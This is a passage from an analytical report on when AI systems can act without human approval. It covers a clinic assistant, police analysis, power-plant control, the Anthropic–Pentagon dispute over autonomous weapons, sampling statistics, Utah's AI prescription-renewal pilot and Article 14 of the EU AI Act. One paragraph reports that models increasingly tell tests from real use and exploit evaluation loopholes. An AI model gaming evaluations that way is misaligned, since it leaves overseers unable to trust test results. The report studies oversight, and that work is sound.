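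The evidence behind this position is mostly qualitative. Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, surveys, product pages and news articles, and considered how autonomy affects values such as safety, privacy and efficiency. They did not measure how often agents cause harm. Some of the benefits they list, such as giving people more help, also increase with autonomy. In the 1980 alarm, people needed a second warning system to find the error, so the case supports having an independent reference at least as much as having a person.

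The position's practical meaning depends on how the paper defines full autonomy. Programming agents now routinely write and run their own code, so that ability alone no longer makes a system unusually autonomous. But the paper's fuller definition refers to running code "beyond predefined constraints", which a programming agent on an isolated computer with no outside connection doesn't do. On this reading, the position requires limits that the system can't rewrite and a person who can stop it, but not approval for every action. Those two requirements seem right for any system that could do severe harm. An assistant that sends appointment reminders by itself could meet both.

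### Earning authority one task at a time

Liu and Liu would grant a system authority separately for each combination of task and action, using their scale from A0 to A4. One document, the "automation scope of practice", would record what the system may do and under what conditions, much as a hospital records which procedures a nurse may perform. A second, the "autonomy safety case", would link each permission to evidence from the place of use and state the remaining risks. If the conditions for a permission are not met, the organisation should withhold, downgrade or suspend it (Liu and Liu).

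The clinic might withhold the assistant's permission to answer questions about children because it has no evidence about them. If the link to the pharmacy's records broke, the clinic would downgrade painkiller replies, so a nurse would have to approve each one until the link worked again. If two dangerous replies went out in a week, it would suspend the assistant's work on painkillers.

The best argument for this position is that medicine already treats people this way. A new surgeon operates under supervision and gains independence one procedure at a time, not through a general judgment that surgeons are safe. The AMA similarly holds that AI agents must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*). A clinic that follows this approach can automate a task the system does reliably without trusting it with another.

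The comparison with surgeons is limited because a supplier can replace the model behind an assistant overnight, leaving the clinic with evidence about a system it no longer uses. Language models may also behave differently when tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A clinic should therefore rely more on staff reviews of drafts from ordinary work than on a special test.

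Liu and Liu ask for independent studies of whether people would classify systems consistently, how much work the documents would take, and how the scheme would affect care. For a small clinic, preparing the documents could cost more than it saves. In that case, it is more sensible to keep the nurse's approval than to skip the evidence.

### Pausing use where review cannot work

Relins and Birks don't accept approval as a remedy, because they think reviewers can check much police analysis only by repeating it. They propose a pause until researchers have developed methods to evaluate general-purpose models on particular police tasks and used those methods to learn how the models behave.

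There is a strong argument for evaluating a system before deploying it. Once a force has paid for a system, cut staff hours and promised savings, it will find withdrawal difficult, and perhaps impossible, even if the evidence turns out badly. New uses also take almost no effort to add, because an officer only has to write a prompt, so evaluators who start after deployment will fall further behind. An organisation that waits can still adopt the technology later.

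Relins and Birks propose that a public body, independent of suppliers, police forces and government, decide when the pause should end. It would publish its methods and findings, authorise particular uses, require new tests when a model changes, and suspend authorisations when the evidence no longer holds. They concede that no country has such a body. In the meantime, they recommend that forces prefer narrow tools wherever these can do the job.

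The main objection to a pause is that it would also harm people. If officers spend an evening reading forty reports about one address, they can't visit another. Relins and Birks accept that the potential benefits are real, but do not estimate how much harm a pause would do. They could answer that research can continue during a pause. For instance, researchers could have a model summarise closed cases, where somebody already knows what happened to the child, without any officer acting on the summaries.

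The argument for a pause is strongest for work that reviewers can check only by repeating it, and much weaker for other uses of the same models. For example, an officer who has just interviewed a witness can correct an AI's note of the interview from memory and the recording. A pause that also covered such notes would be broader than the argument supports.

### When waiting for a person costs lives

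Some people argue that a system should act without approval when people are slower or worse at the task, or unavailable. Waiting for approval can cause deaths, but these attract less attention because they look like the result of ordinary delays. On this view, anyone who demands approval should have to show that it saves more people than it harms, just as anyone who removes it should have to show that the system is safe.

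Evidence supports each part of this argument. A driver can't approve emergency braking in time. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, adding a person lowered performance on tasks where the AI alone did better than a person alone. Spacecraft may have to act when nobody on Earth can reach them. Even Mitchell and colleagues list bomb disposal and work with poisons among the possible benefits of robotic agents. Jia, Evans and Porter (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, argue for letting an AI act alone on a defined subset of patient cases.

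Suppose the clinic receives 40 messages each night, when no nurse is working, and one in 500 describes an emergency. That makes about 29 emergencies a year. If the assistant needs approval for everything, these patients wait until morning. If it can send one pre-approved message without review, telling the patient to get emergency care now, and it recognises 80% of the emergencies, about 23 patients a year get the warning hours earlier.

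If the assistant also wrongly sends the warning in response to 3% of the other messages, about 440 people a year will hear that they need emergency care when they don't, or 19 false alarms for each timely warning. The clinic should allow the message if a timely warning does, on average, more than 19 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. That seems plausible for internal bleeding, though less so if the nearest hospital is already full.

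This argument supports autonomy only for actions that can't wait. It doesn't justify letting the assistant tell patients at night that ibuprofen is safe, since a question about knee pain can usually wait until morning. The argument is also weaker when people are absent because an organisation chose not to employ them, so the clinic should compare the assistant with a nurse on call as well as with an empty office. A system that is better than people on average could still make severe errors more often, so average accuracy isn't enough to justify autonomy.

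### Language models in industrial control

Public agencies have applied such criteria to industrial control, for example. On 3 December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines.

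The guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents because adding them to industrial systems raises more complex safety and security problems. It does not object to automation in general, and CISA acknowledges that engineers have used statistical models and machine learning in critical infrastructure for many years. The US National Security Agency, which also issued the guidance, accepts that AI could improve efficiency and decisions but warns of new risks to the critical functions these systems support (NSA (2025)).

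Marcus Fowler, chief executive of the security company Darktrace Federal, says the guidance encourages caution about relying first on language models for safety decisions. He attributes this to the models' unpredictability and limited explainability, which create "unacceptable risk" where human safety and continuous operation are at stake (SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*). The guidance also stresses training, so that staff can interpret AI output, deal with faults and avoid relying too heavily on AI.

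This reasoning depends on both how severe the harm would be and how hard it is to predict an error. Language models have improved a great deal since the guidance came out, but better average performance only partly addresses these concerns. An engineer who sets a safety limit needs to know the worst the equipment might do, and knowing that a model is usually right isn't enough to determine that.

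Advice about safety decisions does not rule out other uses of a language model, such as summarising maintenance records without controlling any equipment. But if an engineer later uses the summary to decide whether a valve is safe, the summary becomes part of a safety decision.

### The dispute over fully autonomous weapons

Anthropic has refused to let the US Department of War (the Pentagon) use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human in the loop. Its chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei supports partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and accepts that fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence. But he wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for them. He added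 that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist, and that the Department had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

The refusal is therefore conditional, and closer to the view that autonomy must be earned than to the view that nobody should build fully autonomous systems. Anthropic also refused to allow mass domestic surveillance, but mainly because it considers this incompatible with democratic values, and better reliability would not remove that objection.

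In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department to require "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth declared that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". The Department then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

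A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail. A month earlier, a federal judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety.

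Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

The ruling concerned whether the Department could exclude a supplier, not whether Claude could choose targets reliably. The government's strongest argument is that military commanders answer to an elected government for what their weapons do, while a supplier that forbids a lawful use can affect an operation without answering for its outcome. Amodei agrees that the Department, not a private company, makes military decisions. But a manufacturer knows its product's weaknesses and has good reason not to sell it for a purpose it believes is unsafe.

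Settling who decides would not make the weapons reliable. A fully autonomous weapon can kill the wrong people, which nobody can undo, and an enemy has a strong incentive to deceive it. However, the government's concern about shutdowns does reveal a weakness in a common safeguard. Stopping a system can also kill people, whether in a military operation or at a power station that supplies a hospital, so it is not always the safe response to uncertainty that designers often take it to be.

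### A patient's message, a court brief and a power plant

The next table applies the seven criteria to three systems that would act without approval: the clinic's assistant answering the warfarin patient in free text, an AI filing a brief with a court, and a language-model agent changing a setting in a power plant.

| Criterion | Patient's message | Court brief | Power plant setting |
|---|---|---|---|
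| Severe or irreversible harm | Fatal bleeding | Loss of liberty, a home or a large sum | Injury, damage or a blackout |
| No agreed standard | Partly: clinicians agree about ibuprofen, less about what else to say | Partly: a citation is real or invented, but lawyers differ about arguments | Seldom: engineers can usually state safe limits |
| Hidden errors | Likely, because she takes the tablets at home | Opponents look for false statements, but a missing argument may stay hidden | Sensors show many errors, but not slow damage |
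| No time or means to undo | Staff can phone her, if she hasn't taken the tablets | A lawyer can often correct a brief before the court rules | Perhaps only seconds |
| Failure to escalate | A serious risk with vague symptoms | A serious risk if the model is confident about an invented case | A serious risk in unusual conditions |
| Manipulation | Low for this question, higher for addictive drugs | Possible through the other side's documents | High, since a plant is a valuable target |
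| Nobody answerable | The clinic can accept responsibility | The lawyer who signs | The plant's operator |

The clinic should not let the assistant send free text about painkillers to patients on warfarin without a nurse's approval. The harm can be fatal, staff may not hear about it in time, and the assistant may not recognise a vague symptom as a reason to escalate. Approval usually delays a reply by only a few hours. The clinic could still allow the assistant to send the emergency warning at night, and pharmacist-approved replies to patients whose records show no dangerous combination, once it had measured how often the assistant chose the wrong reply. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* divides work similarly, letting agents monitor laboratory values and identify missing tests automatically while riskier actions wait for a clinician.

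An AI should not file a court brief without approval, even if it writes better briefs than most lawyers. Lawyers usually have days or weeks to prepare one, so approval seldom causes a harmful delay, and the client needs someone who answers to the court. The lawyer can check the citations quickly but also has to do some independent research to find contrary cases the draft omits. The argument for acting without a lawyer's approval has some force when a tenant faces eviction and can't afford a lawyer, since an AI's draft may be better than nothing. But the tenant can still decide whether to file it, and software can check the citations first.

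*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that human oversight is most meaningful before irreversible or high-consequence actions, and the same principle applies to machinery. At a power plant, an engineer should approve any change to a boiler's pressure limit, because a mistake could cause an explosion. Conventional protective software should still be able to shut the boiler down without approval, since people would react too slowly and engineers can test the software's fixed rules in advance.

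Smaller adjustments may not need approval. Suppose engineers have shown that a cooling pump is safe at any speed between 60% and 80% of its maximum. The agent could choose a speed within that range to save energy, while separate software rejected any other speed. Even an attacker who took over the agent could then only choose among safe speeds. The engineers would also have to limit how often the speed may change, because switching between 60% and 80% every few seconds could wear out the pump.

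## How much evidence would justify ending case-by-case review?

A clinic that wants to stop having a nurse approve each of its assistant's replies has to argue from a record of past cases. It can't check every reply the assistant might write the way engineers can test a cooling pump at every speed an agent may choose. How long the record must be depends mostly on how rare failures need to be. No record is long enough to justify ending review if the system works around its restrictions or nobody is accountable for its mistakes.

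### The rule of three

Suppose the assistant has answered n messages, each independent of the others, without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely the record. By convention, statisticians rule out values of p that would give the record less than a 5% chance, so the highest value they can't rule out satisfies

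(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n independent cases with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by n (the rule of three).

| Cases without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 (as in the AMIE clinic study) | 3% |
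| 250 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The 3% figure is an upper bound, so an assistant with 100 clean cases may fail much less often. But the clinic's record couldn't rule out a 3% failure rate, which would mean 12 failures a day at 400 replies a day. If one of the reviewed cases is a failure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 cases.

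By the earlier formula, if a death counts as a $10 million loss, a $15 review that fixes 60% of fatal errors pays for itself as long as more than one reply in 400,000 would kill somebody. To show that the assistant is safer than that, the clinic would need 1.2 million replies without a fatal error, which would take more than eight years at 400 a day, and somebody would have to keep checking every reply during that time.

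### Failure rates too low to test

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago in systems such as aircraft controls. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argued that testing can't show that such systems fail as rarely as they need to. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

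Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the difficulty. One is to extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate falls as programmers fix faults, but this still takes far too much testing. The other is to run several separately written versions of a program, assuming they won't all fail together. Experiments can't confirm that assumption at such low failure rates, which is also a reason to be cautious about using several AI models to check one another.

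Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose we know nothing about a system's failure rate except that it has run for t hours without failing. On a standard way of representing that ignorance, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

If s equals t, the chance is one half. A clinic that has 30,000 clean replies and no other evidence should therefore expect only even odds that the next 30,000 will all be clean. To expect better odds, the clinic needs another reason to trust the system, such as knowledge of how it works.

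### What weakens the rule for free text

Free text has no answer key, so the number of failures depends on who is counting. Two pharmacists might read the same 1,000 replies, and one might find no failures while the other finds fifteen, because only the second objects when a reply doesn't ask whether the patient has already taken ibuprofen. The first count gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, and the second gives a measured rate of 1.5%. A clinic can reduce this disagreement by writing down what counts as a failure before anyone reads the replies, and by counting only errors that clinicians agree are dangerous.

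The rule also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. If 1% of the clinic's messages come from patients on warfarin, 30,000 clean cases include only 300 from those patients, and the upper bound for them is 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000. Repeated cases also add less evidence than their number suggests, because ten messages from one patient about one tablet are closer to one case than to ten.

A model update can restart the count of reviewed cases. If a supplier replaces the model every two months, a clinic that handles 400 messages a day can collect only about 24,000 cases on each version. The clinic can run stored messages through the new model, but someone must grade the new replies, and deciding how much of the old evidence still applies takes judgement.

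Finally, most records count a case as clean because a reviewer approved it. If reviewers notice only a share d of the failures, the chance that a case produces a *noticed* failure is p × d, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

If a reviewer catches a third of errors, as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment did, 250 approved cases can't rule out a failure rate of 3.6%. Errors that no reviewer would recognise have a d of zero, so no number of approvals can show how often they occur.

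### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying to end case-by-case review in stages. In January 2026, the state announced that an AI system made by Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The state allowed this through a regulatory sandbox, which lets officials waive certain rules while a company tests a product. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, although it is still titled a draft.

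A patient proves their identity online and photographs the label of their medicine. Doctronic's software looks for a more recent prescription in a national pharmacy database. The AI then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalate the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The AI can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan, so its actions are limited even though its interview is open-ended.

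The permitted list has about 190 drugs. According to a 6 May memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It still includes some drugs that are risky to combine, such as ibuprofen with apixaban or rivaroxaban, which slow blood clotting as warfarin does.

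The agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Review every renewal before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Review every renewal after the AI has issued it |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Review 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Published accounts differ on what the 250 refers to. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, while Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the figure as 250 patients. The second is correct, because phase one under the agreement covers the first 250 patients "processed through the system", regardless of which drugs they take.

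The drug list has at least nine classes, so counting by class would have required at least 2,250 reviewed renewals. If each patient renews one drug, counting by patient gives an average of 1.3 patients per drug in phase one and fewer than seven by the end of phase two. Even seven renewals of a drug without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of one in three. Evidence about one drug applies partly to similar drugs, but less to a drug with unusual dangers.

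### What the physicians' agreement measures

Utah has published results for the first five months of its pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They judged 69% of the escalations right and 31% too cautious. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

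These figures are an encouraging sign that the AI is willing to escalate, which the small models tested by Zheng and colleagues did poorly. A disagreement is also not necessarily a dangerous error. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and said Doctronic had rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most.

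The results are weak evidence for ending review, though. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. They also judged whether renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new kidney problem and the patient didn't mention it, the AI and the physician could both wrongly approve the renewal. In a better test, a second physician would review the patient's full medical record or interview the patient again for a sample of cases.

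A higher figure, 97%, is the share of cases in which at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. A second physician looked at a case only when the first wanted more information, so the second reviews could only raise the score. Suppose the second physicians had read every case and objected to 9% overall, as the first ones did. Their actual objections covered 3% of all cases, so the other 6% would have come from renewals that the first physicians approved. Both physicians would then have approved only 85%.

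The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That suggests the AI's decisions are within the normal range of medical opinion. It also means that the agreement rate is too crude to reveal rare failures. If physicians disagree with each other in roughly one case in eleven, one dangerous renewal in 1,000 cases would hardly change the rate.

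Utah's agreement with Doctronic lists agreement rates as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. The state's second pilot, in which a company called Legion renews psychiatric medicines, sets one for each of two stages. Physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% would have failed, if both pilots measure agreement the same way. Legion's marks are a clear improvement, but they allow four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. A system with nine disagreements in 1,000 requests could have a true disagreement rate of about 1.6%.

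### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every renewal, since the right dose may have changed or new side effects and interactions may have appeared. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment could spend months or years on the wrong treatment. The board also objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

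State officials replied the next day and declined to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they pointed out that a physician still approved every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They invited the board to examine the data.

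The reply answers the case for stopping phase one fairly well, provided the physicians check properly. It is a weaker answer to the board's main argument, about what happens once physicians no longer approve each renewal. A harm that takes a year to develop is unlikely to appear during a phase that lasts a few months, and the physicians reviewing the renewals may never learn of it.

The state responded to some specific concerns. The Office's May memo proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For apixaban and rivaroxaban, it proposed asking patients about bleeding and recent painkiller use before every renewal and sending any worrying answer to a physician. Patients on these drugs would also see a physician after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. The later slides report that the state had removed one drug, clarified the process for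 others and started an independent evaluation. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) had noted that nobody was planning such an evaluation.

In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals. But Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in phase one seven months after launch, and on 12 October *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still described reducing human oversight as a plan. The agreement's first 12 months ended in late October, and it allows one extension of up to a year. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state's experiment now includes two more companies, Nolla and August AI.

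### Finding failures in a sample

In phase three, physicians would check only a sample of renewals, and a sample finds failures slowly. Suppose a clinic checks a random 10% of cases and one case in 1,000 is a failure. The chance that any given case is both a failure and in the sample is

0.1 × 0.001 = 1 in 10,000

so the clinic finds its first failure after 10,000 cases on average. By then, about ten failures have occurred, and nine of them reached patients without anybody at the clinic noticing.

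Ten is only the average, and there is a 12% chance (0.9^20) that the first 20 failures all fall outside the sample. If the reviewer recognises only a third of the failures she checks, the average rises to 30. Checking 5% of cases, the lower end of Utah's range, would double that to 60.

When the clinic reviews only a sample of replies, the average number of failures before discovery doesn't depend on how often they happen. If a bad update raises the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the clinic notices after 1,000 cases instead of 10,000, but about ten patients still receive a faulty reply first. Sampling is therefore a reasonable safeguard when the clinic can tolerate ten failures, and a poor one when a single failure could kill. Reading the sample faster doesn't help, because failures outside it still go unseen.

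A clinic can do better with the same amount of work by sampling unevenly. Suppose a tenth of the messages, those from patients on riskier drugs, contain half of the failures. The clinic could check half of these messages and about 6% of the rest, which still comes to 10% of the total. On average, it would find its first failure after fewer than four had occurred. It shouldn't stop checking the other messages, because it may be wrong about where the failures are.

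### Silent deployment

A clinic can collect part of its evidence before the assistant affects anyone by running it silently, as a hospital might test a risk score. The assistant drafts a reply to every real message, but neither the patient nor the nurse sees it. The nurse answers as usual, and a pharmacist later compares the two replies. Because the draft can't have influenced the nurse's reply, her reply is a more independent reference than her approval of a draft would be. Utah's phase one lacks this advantage because physicians review a recommendation the AI has already made.

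The nurse's reply may be wrong too. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which both AI and people extracted measures of hospital quality from records. When they differed, the AI was right and the person wrong nearly half the time. Counting every difference as an AI failure would therefore have roughly doubled the AI's error count. Somebody has to settle each difference, and should also check some of the cases where the two agree, since both may have missed the same thing.

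Silent deployment can't show what happens once people act on the output. Poursoltan and colleagues note that it doesn't show whether a system improves patients' outcomes. It also can't show whether nurses will come to rely on the drafts. It suits single replies better than conversations. Doctronic's AI chooses each question based on the patient's last answer, so a silent copy would soon ask questions the patient had never answered. A company can test conversations with actors or simulated patients instead, but those cases may differ from real ones.

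### Safety cases

When tests alone can't show that failures are rare enough, an organisation needs to combine them with other evidence. It can do this in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. A safety case starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each, along with reasons for doubt. Liu and Liu's "autonomy safety case" applies the idea to clinical AI.

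Suppose the clinic wants its assistant to choose among the pharmacists' approved replies without a nurse. The clinic claims that fewer than one warfarin patient in 100,000 who asks about painkillers will receive a reply meant for somebody who takes no other medicines. Testing this directly would take 300,000 clean cases from such patients. But a dangerous reply goes out only if the assistant chooses the wrong reply and separate software that checks the pharmacy's record fails to block it. If the assistant errs in 1 case in 1,000 and the software in 1 in 100, and the failures are unrelated, a dangerous reply goes out once in 100,000 cases. Showing those two rates takes about 3,000 clean cases for the assistant and 300 for the software.

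The argument holds only if the failures are unrelated. If the assistant goes wrong only when the pharmacy's record is missing the patient's warfarin, the software will fail in the same cases, and the true rate is 1 in 1,000. This is Butler and Finelli's objection to separately written programs. The clinic can't answer it with more of the same tests, but it can look for shared causes. It would find one quickly here, since both checks use the same record. Asking every patient what else they take would give the assistant a second source.

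A safety case also shows which evidence addresses a different question. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The study is relevant to whether the AI can reason about patients, but it is weak evidence about renewals, where the danger is often a slow change that the patient hasn't noticed. The company's founders were also among the study's authors. People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so somebody with no stake in the result should look for its flaws.

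### Conditions for restoring review

A clinic that adopts staged autonomy should decide in advance what would make it restore review, because doing so will look expensive once the clinic is saving money. Utah can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time and for any reason, but the agreement doesn't specify what result would return the system from sampling to full review. Officials would therefore have to decide under pressure from the company, its patients and its critics.

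For the clinic's assistant, sensible conditions would include:

- one severe error, whether a reviewer, a patient or a pharmacist finds it
- a new model, or a change to its instructions or sources of information
- a sudden rise or fall in the share of cases it escalates
- a new group of patients or a new kind of question
- a breakdown in the checks themselves, such as a week in which nobody reads the sample

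Less serious errors need a numerical limit. Suppose the clinic accepts one such failure in 1,000 replies and checks 200 replies a week. It might restore review whenever a week's sample contains two or more failures. At the accepted rate, that would happen by chance in about 2% of weeks, or once a year. If the rate rose to 1 in 100, the sample would reach that limit in 59% of weeks, so the clinic would usually respond within a fortnight, but the assistant would produce about 20 failures a week until then. Restoring review after a single failure would be quicker, but at the accepted rate it would cause a false alarm roughly every five or six weeks.

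To restore full review of 400 drafts, a clinic also needs 20 nurse-hours a day, which it can't find right away if it has moved its nurses to other work. It should therefore plan what patients will get in the meantime, such as slower replies or only the approved ones. The nurses who return will also need to have kept up their skill at answering messages themselves.

A clinic can restore review for some cases without restoring it for all. The Office's May memo, for example, proposed additional physician visits and checks for groups of riskier drugs, such as corticosteroids and drugs that slow clotting. Tightening review for one group of cases is usually better than restoring it for the whole system at once, because a clinic will hesitate less over a small step.

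### Comparison with the people replaced

One view is that the right standard for an AI is the error rate of the people it would replace. The doctors, nurses and pharmacists who handle renewals today make mistakes, and nobody requires a new doctor to complete 30,000 cases without an error. Demanding near-perfection from an AI could leave patients with the current service even when the AI would be better.

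In its May memo, the Office develops this argument in response to critics who wanted Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record before renewing any prescription. It says that clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, that online doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and that pharmacists in most states may give emergency refills based on dispensing records. It also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take medicines as prescribed. An AI that renews a prescription in minutes might prevent some of those deaths.

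The memo acknowledges where the comparison fails. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. A full record also matters most for long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. The Office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or speak to a clinician. That seems a reasonable compromise while a physician approves each renewal, but information that patients decline to share will matter more without that approval.

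The comparison also needs data that are seldom available. The memo acknowledges that national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited, and the Office's status page reported no robust evidence yet of the pilot's benefits. Measuring both error rates would take a large study. To distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000 with reasonable confidence, researchers would need about 23,500 cases handled by people and the same number handled by the AI, all graded the same way.

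An AI with the same error rate as clinicians could still pose a greater risk to patients. Clinicians make different mistakes, so a patient who gets bad advice from one may get good advice from the next. An AI that overlooks a particular combination of drugs will probably overlook it for every patient who takes both, at every renewal. An automated service may also handle far more renewals than the people it replaces, and it removes some of the appointments at which a doctor would have noticed another problem. A fair comparison would therefore follow similar patients under both arrangements for long enough to see who becomes ill, and count patients who went without their medicine as well as those who received the wrong one.

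## What do laws and regulators require of human review?

Some laws reserve certain decisions for people, so a clinic may be legally barred from ending case-by-case review even when it has good evidence for doing so. Other laws require only that a person be able to step in. Few of them require anyone to measure how many errors that person catches.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for diagnosis and patient management, according to Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Control*. The rule on human oversight is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversight must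 be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect malfunctions
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state"

An inspector could check the powers in (d) and (e) by looking at whether the software lets the nurse discard a draft and switch the assistant off. The abilities in (a) to (c) are much harder to check, and experiments suggest that information and training don't guarantee them. Few participants in the heart-sound trial noticed that the classifier had stopped working, and faulty advice misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their training. A provider might comply with (b) by putting a warning about automation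 bias in the manual, which would make reviewers aware of the problem without helping them to resist it.

A forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, argues that people trust accurate systems more and so notice fewer of their failures, and that Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses such problems. It is unfair to say the article doesn't acknowledge them, since Article 14(4)(b) names automation bias. But the post is mostly right that the article doesn't seriously address them, because it doesn't require a remedy that works.

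Article 14 also doesn't generally require a human in the loop. A system that acts by itself while somebody watches could comply, provided the oversight suits its risks and degree of autonomy. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each of them catches a third of false matches, together they catch 56% when their mistakes are unrelated, but still only a third when the same resemblances fool them both. A false match in police, border, migration or asylum work can lead to somebody losing their liberty, but the two-person rule doesn't apply there if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

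The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The Act sets no minimum review time, but "support" could reasonably include time, so a clinic that gives a nurse 72 seconds to check each draft has arguably failed to support her.

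Bignami and colleagues cite an estimate that complying with the Act could cost up to €29,277 a year for one AI product. At the $15 per review assumed earlier, a clinic checking 400 drafts a day would spend more than that in six days. The paperwork may be a serious burden for a small developer, but a clinic that reviews every output would spend far more on reviewers.

### When the AI Act's rules apply

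None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. Duties for uses the Act lists separately, such as credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

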